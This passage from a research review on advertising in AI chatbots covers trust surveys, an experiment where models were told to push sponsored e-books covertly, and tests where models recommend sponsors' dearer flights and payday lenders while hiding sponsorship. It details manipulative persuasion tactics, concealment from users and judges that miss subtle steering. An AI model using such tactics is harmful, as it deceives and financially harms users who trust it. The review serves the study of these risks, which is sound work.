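ChatGPT's ads appear outside its answers, so Tang and colleagues' results don't apply to them directly. *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) came closer to ChatGPT's design in two online experiments comparing text and image ads at the top, at the bottom, in a sidebar and embedded in the conversation. Introducing ads didn't reduce satisfaction or trust.

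This is the best experimental support for the view that people can accept ads in a chatbot. But participants in an online experiment have less reason to worry about a sponsor's influence than someone using the assistant to choose a mortgage. Zhuang and colleagues also found that people retained some memory of brands in embedded ads, though few explicitly recognised them. Although satisfaction and trust had held up, they concluded that policymakers urgently need stricter disclosure standards for embedded ads.

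### What people say in surveys

Two 2026 surveys of Americans seem to show opposite results on trust. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* covers one from the polling company Ipsos, part of its regular Consumer Tracker. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* describes the other, which the market research firm ran on its own platform.

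| | Ipsos | Zappi |
|---|---|---|
| Published or conducted | Published February 2026 | Conducted May 2026 |
| Sample | 1,085 US adults | 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants |
| Subject of the question | Whether ads would reduce trust in AI search results | How trustworthy ads in AI assistants would feel beside Google search ads |
| Main result | 63% agreed (27% strongly, 36% somewhat); 24% disagreed | 82% said at least as trustworthy, including 33% who said more |

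Ipsos asked about trust in the results, while Zappi asked about trust in the ads. Someone who thinks an ad for hot sauce is as honest in ChatGPT as on Google may still wonder whether the sauce company influenced the recipe ChatGPT gives them. Zappi also found that 33% of respondents feared answers would become biased toward advertisers, 28% feared ads would become hard to tell from real answers, and only 13% had no major concerns.

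The samples also differed in their experience with AI tools. When Ipsos ran its survey, only just over half of US adults had tried an AI search tool, so many respondents were judging a product they had never used. More than half of Zappi's respondents used an assistant at least once a day. People who already like a product may be more forgiving of ads in it, but they also know better how ads could make it worse.

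Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree can exaggerate agreement, because some people agree with almost anything. This probably doesn't explain much of the Ipsos result, because 52% of respondents in the same survey disagreed that ads would make buying things simpler, while 36% agreed.

Of the free-assistant users Zappi surveyed, 60% said they would keep using them with ads, 17% said they would pay to avoid ads, and 17% said they would switch to an assistant without them. But people may keep using a free assistant even if ads make them trust it less.

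Ads may also change what people tell the assistant. In Zappi's survey, 27% of respondents said they would become less willing to use personalisation at all, and another 25% said they would keep the assistant's memory on but opt out of ad targeting. If people in the first group followed through, they would get less relevant answers even if advertisers had no influence on what the assistant said. For example, a host who stops mentioning a guest's nut allergy because of the ads could get a recipe that contains nuts.

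### OpenAI's trust metrics

On 26 March 2026, 45 days after it began testing ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It also reported that users rarely dismissed ads and that the ads were becoming more relevant. OpenAI cited these results to support expanding the pilot to other countries.

This evidence has an important advantage over the surveys and experiments because it comes from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. But OpenAI gave no figures and didn't define its trust metrics, which might be survey answers, how often people returned, or something else. It also didn't say whether it had compared users who saw ads with similar users who didn't.

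The choice of comparison matters because few people were seeing ads on any given day in March. If one user in five sees ads and trust among them falls by five points on a 100-point scale, average trust among all users falls by only one point, which OpenAI could easily miss or attribute to something else. If it surveyed only people still using ChatGPT, it would also miss anyone who had left because of the ads.

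A low dismissal rate is hard to interpret. Users may leave an ad open because they find it useful, because they don't mind it, or because ignoring it takes less effort than opening a menu. Someone who hates seeing a hot sauce ad with a recipe may scroll past without dismissing it, just like someone who doesn't mind it.

OpenAI has also loosened its rules on sensitive topics and introduced larger ads since March. Even if its early result was correct, it applied to an American pilot with fewer and simpler ads. ChatGPT remains very widely used, so ads haven't driven most people away. But its wide use doesn't show how many users trust its recommendations less, or how many more people would use it without ads.

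### Why the findings differ

People's stated intentions often predict their behavior poorly. In Zappi's survey, 43% of respondents said they would probably click through to an advertiser's website after seeing a relevant ad. Search Engine Journal reports that some early advertisers in ChatGPT got clicks on about 0.91% of ad views. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a person who clicks on one relevant ad may ignore many others. Even so, people could overstate their objections to ads in surveys, just as they may overstate their interest.

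Users' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports book-buying experiments in which people chose sponsored products far more often when a chatbot actively promoted them. Those purchases may show only that the promotion worked, though an operator could read them as a sign of trust.

Whether users recognise an ad probably explains more of the disagreement. People in the Ipsos survey learned about the ads from the question itself, while many of Tang and colleagues' participants never realised there were any. Psychologists have long found that people scrutinise a recommendation more when they notice a commercial motive behind it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites this research, along with a 2026 finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people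 will pay for products recommended by AI, relative to products recommended by humans.

A label can therefore lower trust simply by giving users accurate information. The drop is bad for the operator, but it may benefit a user who would otherwise have relied too much on a sponsored suggestion. If the ad has no influence on the answer, as OpenAI's rules require, the label could also make users doubt an answer that deserves their trust. A trust score could drop by the same amount in either case, so an operator that tried only to keep the score high would have a reason to make its labels easy to miss.

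Users' reactions to ads could improve or worsen over time. In half an hour with an unfamiliar chatbot, people have little chance to get used to ads, or to buy something and regret it. After a year, ads might seem as ordinary as they do on a search page, or a few bad recommendations might have made users suspicious of everything the assistant suggests. To find out, an operator would have to keep some randomly chosen users free of ads for months and compare them with everyone else.

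Trust in one answer can also change separately from trust in the chatbot or in AI generally. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants used an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics. They rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 among participants without the interface, and were more likely to see its advice as biased. After the researchers told both groups about the manipulation at the end, trust in AI generally was lower than at the start in both.

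This chatbot was deliberately manipulative and wasn't selling anything, so a labelled ad below a recipe should do much less damage. A chatbot that hid ads in its answers might be more comparable. Its company could keep users' trust until they found out, and then they might also lose some trust in competitors' assistants that had no ads.

### Enjoyment and comfort

Researchers have measured trust much more often than emotional value, and tests of chatbot ads tend to judge the user's experience by quality and credibility. *GEM-Bench* (2025) measures user satisfaction through accuracy, naturalness, personality and trust. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two ad placements read more smoothly, felt more trustworthy and left the answer more useful. Labelling the ad changed which placement they preferred. Participants weren't asked whether they felt comfortable or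 enjoyed the conversation.

Tang and colleagues came closest to measuring emotional value in a chatbot with ads. Their participants rated how friendly and pleasant the chatbot was, along with qualities such as competence and responsibility. GPT-4o with hidden ads got the highest combined score. This suggests that hidden ads don't necessarily make a chatbot seem colder. However, the instruction to appeal to the user could have raised this score more than any of the other scores.

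Some participants' comments suggest otherwise. One said that people sometimes like to just talk to AI and don't want it to push products on them, and that ads made it seem less genuine. An ad could matter more in that kind of conversation than when someone asks for recipes, because a person who wants company may take it as a sign that the chatbot was being warm in order to sell something. An operator would learn little about that person from a rating averaged over tasks like writing cover letters and planning trips.

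Ads kept separate from a chatbot's answer can also bother users. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) cites earlier research in which banner ads made people remember less, increased their mental effort, and left them frustrated and annoyed. The paper still treats such ads as the lesser problem because users can at least tell them apart from the answer.

An experiment without ads gives the best indication that users can trust a chatbot less and still feel just as comforted by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter people and take their side. Some saw a label warning them about this. The warnings slightly reduced moral trust in the chatbot (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and willingness to return (by 0.11 to 0.15), but had no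 measurable effect on how understood, validated and cared for participants felt.

If labelled ads work in a similar way, users might still find an assistant comforting after they have begun to doubt its motives. Asking them only whether the chat made them feel better, or only whether they trusted the assistant, wouldn't show both their doubt and how much they still depended on it for comfort.

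## Can a chatbot steer purchases without being noticed?

In an experiment in early 2026, 61% of people whose chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored e-books chose one, and fewer than a quarter of that group noticed any bias. When the chatbot merely listed the sponsored books first, 27% chose one.

### An experiment with e-books

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University describe the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Both of its parts were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The participants were 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each searched a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, and picked one to receive free.

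The system randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so on average these books were as good and as relevant as the others. A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

The researchers put about 400 people in each of five groups:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
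- Chat placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Chat persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never admit it.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book.
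- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly enough that nobody would suspect it.

People in the chat groups used one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The results didn't differ significantly between models.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, toward which books. They could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them make that decision again.

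| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1, before → after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% → 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% → 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% → 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% → 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% → 33.0% |

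Participants named any books they thought the chatbot favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the two placement groups differed by 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. The danger in this experiment therefore came much more from what the model wrote about the books than from the chat format or the order of the list. The chat placement group can't show whether a model would favour a sponsor without being told to, because the model in that group was told to ignore sponsorship. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question.

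Participants enjoyed the chatbot just as much when it was steering them, so an operator that looked only at satisfaction ratings would have seen no sign of the steering. The chat placement and chat persuasion groups both rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page. Participants in all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them.

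### How the chatbots persuaded people

The models chose their own tactics. The researchers read conversations to compile a list of eleven tactics, then had three newer language models check all 1,207 persuasion chats for each one. They counted a tactic only when all three agreed, and the results closely matched their own judgments on a sample.

Some tactics made the sponsored book sound better. In the chat persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The models also tied the sponsored book to the user's stated tastes (65 points more often), made plausible claims about its reputation that the catalogue couldn't confirm (43 points) and cited its popularity (33 points). False claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

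Other tactics made the alternatives sound worse. The models attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Someone who asked for a Second World War novel, for example, might read a paragraph on why the sponsored one was perfect for them, then see another dismissed as a slow wartime drama.

This second kind of tactic seems to have mattered more. Caveats about rival books were the strongest predictor that a person would choose the sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of rivals and then by appeals to the user's tastes. But the models decided when to use each tactic, so these are only correlations. A model might have added more caveats about other books when the user already seemed interested in the sponsored one. When the researchers added features such as the length of each description to the analysis,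 no individual tactic remained a statistically significant predictor.

Models that had to hide their intent used most of these tactics less. Their descriptions of sponsored books were on average 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 when models didn't have to hide their intent, and flat descriptions of rivals almost disappeared. People chose sponsored books somewhat less often as a result, but still 14 percentage points more often than with placement alone. They were not significantly more likely to notice bias than people in the placement groups, where the models weren't trying to persuade anyone.

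### Why the label did so little

Labelling the sponsored books and warning people beforehand lowered the share who chose one by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out an effect, because the margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase and the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 15-point reduction would have left the chatbot with most of its influence.

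One reason may be that the label warned readers only about the praise for the sponsored book, while the chatbot also undersold the other four. Readers who ignored all the praise still had no fair description of the alternatives. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, using the label to promote the book.

The low detection score in this group is harder to interpret because the survey asked whether people had noticed any "bias". Someone who had seen the labels might reasonably have answered no, since the chatbot had been open about promoting those books. People also had little reason to avoid a sponsored book that sounded good, and they lost little by ignoring the label because the sponsored books were as good as the rest.

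The experiment on flattering chatbots, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, gives some support to the view that warnings have limited effects. The warnings slightly lowered trust but didn't measurably change how right the 2,610 participants thought they had been in their personal conflicts or how willing they were to repair the relationships. Being flattered about a quarrel is very different from being sold a book, but in both cases people who had read a warning were influenced about as much as people who hadn't.

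### Were the buyers worse off?

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots really convinced people, because those in the persuasion groups were at least as likely to keep their book as those in the placement groups. Most of those who kept it also stood by their decision after learning about the sponsorship. In the chat persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people (17%) who first chose the book over the dollar then switched to the money. In the search group, 10 of about 133 (8%) switched.

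However, more than 60% of participants in every group chose the dollar over keeping their book, so many of the people a chatbot had steered had picked a book they valued at less than $1.

Keeping the book is also weak evidence that a person wasn't harmed. Suppose a reader would get $6 worth of enjoyment from the book she would have picked on her own, and $3 worth from the sponsored one. She would keep either book rather than take the dollar, but the steering leaves her $3 worse off. The figures also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't. The chatbot changed the choice of roughly four in ten people. Even if those people were 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the rate for the whole group would fall by only about 4 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

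The people who switched to the dollar after learning of the sponsorship may have realised they didn't want the book, or they may have resented the manipulation. In the labelled group, 23 people switched, nearly as many as in the unlabelled group, although they had known from the start that some books were sponsored. They may have learned only at the end how hard the chatbot had been pushing those books.

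The experiment's design kept any harm small. The books were free, and the sponsored ones were no worse than the others. Real advertisers may sell worse or more expensive products, and they have to recover the cost of their ads.

Zac and Gal tested steering that could cost people money. They gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary online search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items. People who used the steering chatbot didn't detect the manipulation. They spent on average over €1 more than people who used search, but the products they bought weren't rated any higher.

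This is better evidence of harm, although customer ratings are a rough guide to quality and might not reflect how long a shirt lasts. The participants who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini also spent more than those who used search, so the instruction to steer doesn't explain the whole increase. Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to the chatbots' tendency to recommend well-known brands over bestsellers. People using the chatbots spent more even though they reported less trust than people using search, so distrusting an assistant may give users little protection from its influence.

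### Would this work in a real assistant?

The e-book experiment is more informative about which product people choose once they have decided to get one than about whether a chatbot can persuade them to buy. Everyone in it had come to pick a book, chose from a short list and paid nothing. Most people who see an ad in ChatGPT aren't about to buy anything, and about one in a hundred clicks on it. The 61% figure therefore doesn't mean that a persuasive chatbot could sell a product to most of its users.

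The experiment also covered only a single session of shopping for books, which are cheap. People might check more carefully before buying a laptop or taking out a loan, but they would also lose more if the chatbot misled them. Over months of use, they might become suspicious of the chatbot's recommendations, or rely on it so much that they stopped comparing options. Real ads could also be more persuasive, because the experiment picked sponsored books at random, while an advertiser would target the people most likely to want its product.

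No major operator says it tells its assistant to persuade users for advertisers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model helps choose ChatGPT's ads but works separately from the system that writes replies. If that separation holds, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the experiment's placement groups, where the sponsor gained little. Microsoft's Copilot is harder to classify because its "ad voice" could be a neutral explanation or a sales pitch, depending on how Microsoft instructs the model.

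Operators can also change their policies. When ChatGPT's ads launched, Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) called them harmless enough but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT". For example, OpenAI has proposed chats with advertisers, in which users could meet a chatbot whose job is to sell, as in the persuasion groups.

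The models' own standards may limit covert persuasion, but the experiment couldn't test by how much. In both groups without labels, the models' instructions included a true statement that participants had consented to being deceived. A model might be less likely to deceive users who hadn't consented. But an operator could include the same statement when it was false, or train its model to comply without it.

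### Exposing the tactics

A more detailed warning than "Sponsored" can make people harder to influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal, such as encouraging risky decisions when someone asked about managing money. About half used the interface, and the others used an ordinary chat window.

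After the chatbot's third reply, the interface showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and what its goal might be. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

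People rated a statement's truth on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Ratings from those without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points toward the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) for those with it.

Trust in the chatbot fell too. People with the interface doubted the chatbot's intentions and rated it 2.8 out of 7 for being ethical, compared with 4.6 among people without the interface. Capability ratings fell less, from 5.1 to 4.1. Ratings of intention to follow at least some of its advice were also lower, at 3.2 compared with 4.2. When the researchers revealed the hidden goal after the chat, the intention rating fell to 3.6 among people who hadn't had the interface, still above the 3.2 among those who had. This suggests that warning people during a conversation may work better than telling them afterwards.

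The experiment measured beliefs and intentions, not purchases. Some participants may also have reported less change in their beliefs because the interface made it obvious that they were supposed to resist. Even with the interface, about 40% of users' messages carried on the conversation without any objection. The researchers tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so they couldn't tell which of them helped.

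People have a much stronger reason to resist a harmful goal than a sponsored e-book, so the same interface might help them less against a chatbot that only recommends one good novel over another. It is therefore unclear whether people need an explanation of each tactic or only a label.

The larger obstacle is detecting the manipulation. The interface identified the chatbot's tactics from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. An operator secretly steering its users would have no reason to share such a plan. Working from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately on which tactics the chatbot used, and a language model's agreement with them was barely above chance. Zac and Gal had more success with a neutral model, which detected manipulative framing with moderate accuracy, but their chatbot had the single, simpler aim of getting people to spend more.

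## Will a model favour a sponsor over its user?

If the company running a language model asks it to favour sponsors, even mildly, most models will at least sometimes recommend a sponsor's product over a cheaper equivalent. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 23 models a choice between two similar flights, where the sponsoring airline's flight cost more than twice as much on average. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. These models had only a general request to favour sponsors, which left them room to put the user first, whereas those in the e-book experiment had orders to push the sponsored books hard.

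### Seven conflicts of interest

Wu and colleagues began by listing seven situations that create a conflict of interest. Their standard of good behaviour was the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the other person needs and no more. Relevance means keeping to the point, and manner means being brief and clear. In each situation, the response that favours the company breaks at least one maxim.

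| Situation | Response that favours the company | Maxims broken |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equal, but the sponsor's costs more | Recommend the sponsor's product | Relevance |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor's product | Relevance, quantity |
| The user is comparing a sponsor's product with another | Promote the sponsor's with lies or flowery language | Quality, manner |
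| The user might hesitate over a sponsored product | Leave out the sponsorship | Quantity, manner |
| The sponsor's product has a flaw | Hide the flaw | Quantity, manner |
| The model can do a task that a sponsor also sells | Send the user to the sponsor | Manner |
| The sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway | Relevance |

Some of these responses could also break US law. For example, the Federal Trade Commission treats it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective when companies have paid for their places in it.

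Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation apply better to a chatbot than to a car salesman. Buyers know that a salesman works for the dealer, so they are wary of what he says, but calling a chatbot an assistant encourages users to treat it as a partner.

### The flight test

Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking website. Its system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts, named three sponsoring airlines. The instruction was to "prioritize displaying" their flights in one version and to guide customers towards them in another. A user then asked for a flight to Mumbai that day. The model's options were two economy flights from New York at similar times: a sponsor's for $1,200 to $1,500 and another airline's for $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues picked the airlines at random, so the sponsor's flight was no better on average.

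The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (answering straight away or reasoning first).

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor's flight 83% of the time. The rate was 70% for the Chinese model Qwen-3 Next, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude never recommended the sponsor's flight when it used extended thinking, so its 28% average implies a rate of about 56% without it. An operator that turned off extended thinking to save money could therefore make the same model much less protective of users.

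Suppose the sponsor's flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600, the middle of each price range. A user who follows the recommendation pays $750 more for much the same journey. If the website earns a 10% commission on sponsors' tickets, it gains $135. It would gain $13.50 at 1% and $270 at 20%, but the user loses $750 in every case. A user who bought the cheaper ticket and paid the website $135 for honest advice would still be $615 better off.

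Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth to see which affected the models more. They summarised each model's behaviour with a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and log-odds of zero mean 50%. The cheaper flight costs c₁, the sponsor's flight costs c₂, the user's wealth is w and the commission rate is r. The parameter α is the model's general tendency to recommend sponsors, β is how much it responds to the user's loss, and γ is how much it responds to the company's gain. Because the formula divides the loss by the user's wealth, losing $750 counts ten times as much for someone with $5,000 as for someone with $50,000.

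The models mostly followed the request to favour sponsors, but held back somewhat when the user seemed unable to pay. Most responded to the user's loss, but less consistently to the size of the commission, unlike a salesperson who pushes harder for a bigger bonus.

### Richer and poorer users

On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight to 64.1% of richer users and 48.6% of poorer ones. The gap between the two groups was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Reasoning before answering raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by 9, though the drop could be due to chance.

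Income may not explain the whole gap, because the two types of user also had different reasons to travel. The richer users, such as a neurosurgeon or a senior lawyer, were travelling for a concert, a retreat or a holiday. The poorer users, such as a warehouse worker or a single parent, were travelling because of a family emergency or a problem with their landlord. A model might have treated someone in trouble more carefully whatever their income.

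Some models recommended flights that users couldn't afford. When a user had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsor's more expensive one 21.4% of the time. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the rate rose to 31.5%. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor's flight to 93% of poorer users who could afford neither.

A richer user can more easily afford to lose $750 but gets nothing extra for the money. Wu and colleagues also worry that people might learn to pretend to be poorer or richer to get better advice from a chatbot.

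### Interruptions, hidden sponsors and payday loans

In another experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsor's flight anyway, GPT-5.1 in more than 80% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. This is a small nuisance if the model states the price, since the user can say no. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and most recent models gave the price.

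When the models brought up a sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsor's flight more favourably than the one the user had chosen, but it was among the worst at disclosing sponsorship. An operator could fix this without a better model by labelling sponsors' flights on its website.

Wu and colleagues then tested two kinds of service. The system prompt asked models to promote sponsors only when they believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. One user needed help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but many also advertised a study service.

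The other user was short of money. In some trials they were a few hundred dollars behind on rent, and in others they couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother or had gambled away their savings. The sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high cost. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsor's flight | Advertised an unneeded study service | Recommended a payday lender |
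|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

None of these models was the safest in every test. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to someone who didn't need one, yet it usually recommended a payday lender to someone the loan might ruin. An operator can't assume that a model that does well in one kind of conflict will do well in another. These models are about a year old, and the rates for current ones could be quite different.

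### What held up in a second test

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer users, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

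However, only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original. The two studies tested different models, but the scoring method also affects the result. Maier and colleagues had three LLM judges score the same thousand replies from the open-weight models. GPT-4o classified 47% of them as recommending the sponsor, another judge 65% and a third 71%. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a typical model is counted as favouring the sponsor more than half the time.

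The judges disagreed even more about disclosure. One found hidden sponsorship in 5% of replies, while the other two found it in about a third. The original finding that models usually hide sponsorship is therefore less certain than the finding that they recommend sponsors' flights.

Small mistakes in the software also produced very misleading results. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the judge so little space that it ran out while reasoning, before giving a verdict, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%. In another, the judge could see the model's private reasoning and counted mentions of sponsors there as disclosure, even though users would never have seen them. This made the rate of hidden sponsorship look like 3%. The software also saved some models' answers as blank because they arrived in the wrong field. A company could make any of these mistakes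 and conclude in good faith that its assistant was safe.

Maier and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's general tendency to favour sponsors (α) at 0.81 and reported this as a close match to the 0.86 in the original study by Wu and colleagues. The match is probably an error, because 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while 0.86 seems to be a probability already. Wu and colleagues give a score of 0 to Claude 4.5 Opus, which essentially never chose the sponsor in that test, and a score of 0 in log-odds would mean 50%. The two estimates for GPT-3.5 are therefore about 17 percentage points apart.

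The finding about wealth and commission held up much better. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. This makes it more likely that wealth itself caused at least part of the gap between richer and poorer users.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures may overstate promotion, because Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against such loans. They read 30 random replies and estimated the resulting error at below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out an error several times larger.

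Neither group of researchers ran the flight test without a sponsor instruction, so their results don't show exactly how many of these recommendations the sponsorship caused. Models would probably rarely choose a flight at twice the price on their own.

### What users can do

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The most effective request was to put every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

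| Added to the user's message | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also included an instruction to choose on price. Without a table, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked almost as well, so a table alone might be much less effective.

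This kind of request is easy to write for flights, where two options can differ mainly in price. Someone choosing a mattress or a therapist may not know what to ask for, which is often why they are asking a chatbot. The request also can't reveal options the operator has kept out of the conversation, and it only helps people who already suspect a problem. Maier and colleagues accept that it would do little for someone in financial distress who is recommended a payday loan.

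An instruction from the operator to act only in the customer's interest lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, but the users' request worked better. The operator had left its request to favour sponsors in place when it gave this instruction. An operator that wanted to protect its customers could delete the request to favour sponsors.

### Newer models and subtler influence

A model can also help a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about what they wanted. A separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then chose between two products based on the shopper's honest answer.

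In one example, a sponsor's headphones are much more comfortable than a rival's, the rival's are much better on another feature, and both have the same battery life. If the model asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper may truthfully say comfort, even if they care most about the feature on which the rival wins. The recommender then picks the sponsor's headphones, even though the conversation contains no false statements.

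GPT-6 Sol asked such questions when Li explicitly told it to leave out the rival's main strength. The recommender chose the sponsor's product in 70% of 40 cases, compared with 40% after neutral questions. The change made the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. When Li told the model only to stay helpful and that the platform would benefit from selling one of the products, the result was the same as with neutral questions.

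That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models resist sponsors in general. GPT-6 Sol only had to write the question, not recommend a flight or mention a lender, and all 40 cases were variations on one simple choice. The experiment shows more clearly that checking a chatbot's final answers can miss this kind of influence. An LLM judge rated all 20 of the one-sided cases it examined as consistent with what the shopper said. It flagged the problem only when prompted to check whether the question covered the important trade-off.

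A model's role, as well as its instructions, may affect whether it favours a sponsor. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*, a September 2026 paper that Li cites, Wadi and Ma varied which party a shopping agent worked for and concluded that the role it was given could bias it towards sponsors. If they are right, an operator could bias recommendations just by describing the assistant as the shop's agent, without mentioning a particular sponsor.

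Models may also favour the company that made them. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests in which coding assistants could choose which company's AI to build into a program. Claude chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. This preference could be innocent, because a model may know its maker's software best. But when the testers said the competitor's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude didn't. Claude had been the most resistant to favouring outside sponsors' flights and loans, so a model that resists advertisers may still favour its own maker.

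### Training a model to sell

A model can learn to mislead customers even if nobody asks it to favour a sponsor. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write better sales pitches. The training worked in four steps:

1. The model wrote two pitches for an electronics product, based on its description on Amazon.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who compared the pitches and chose one.
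3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred.
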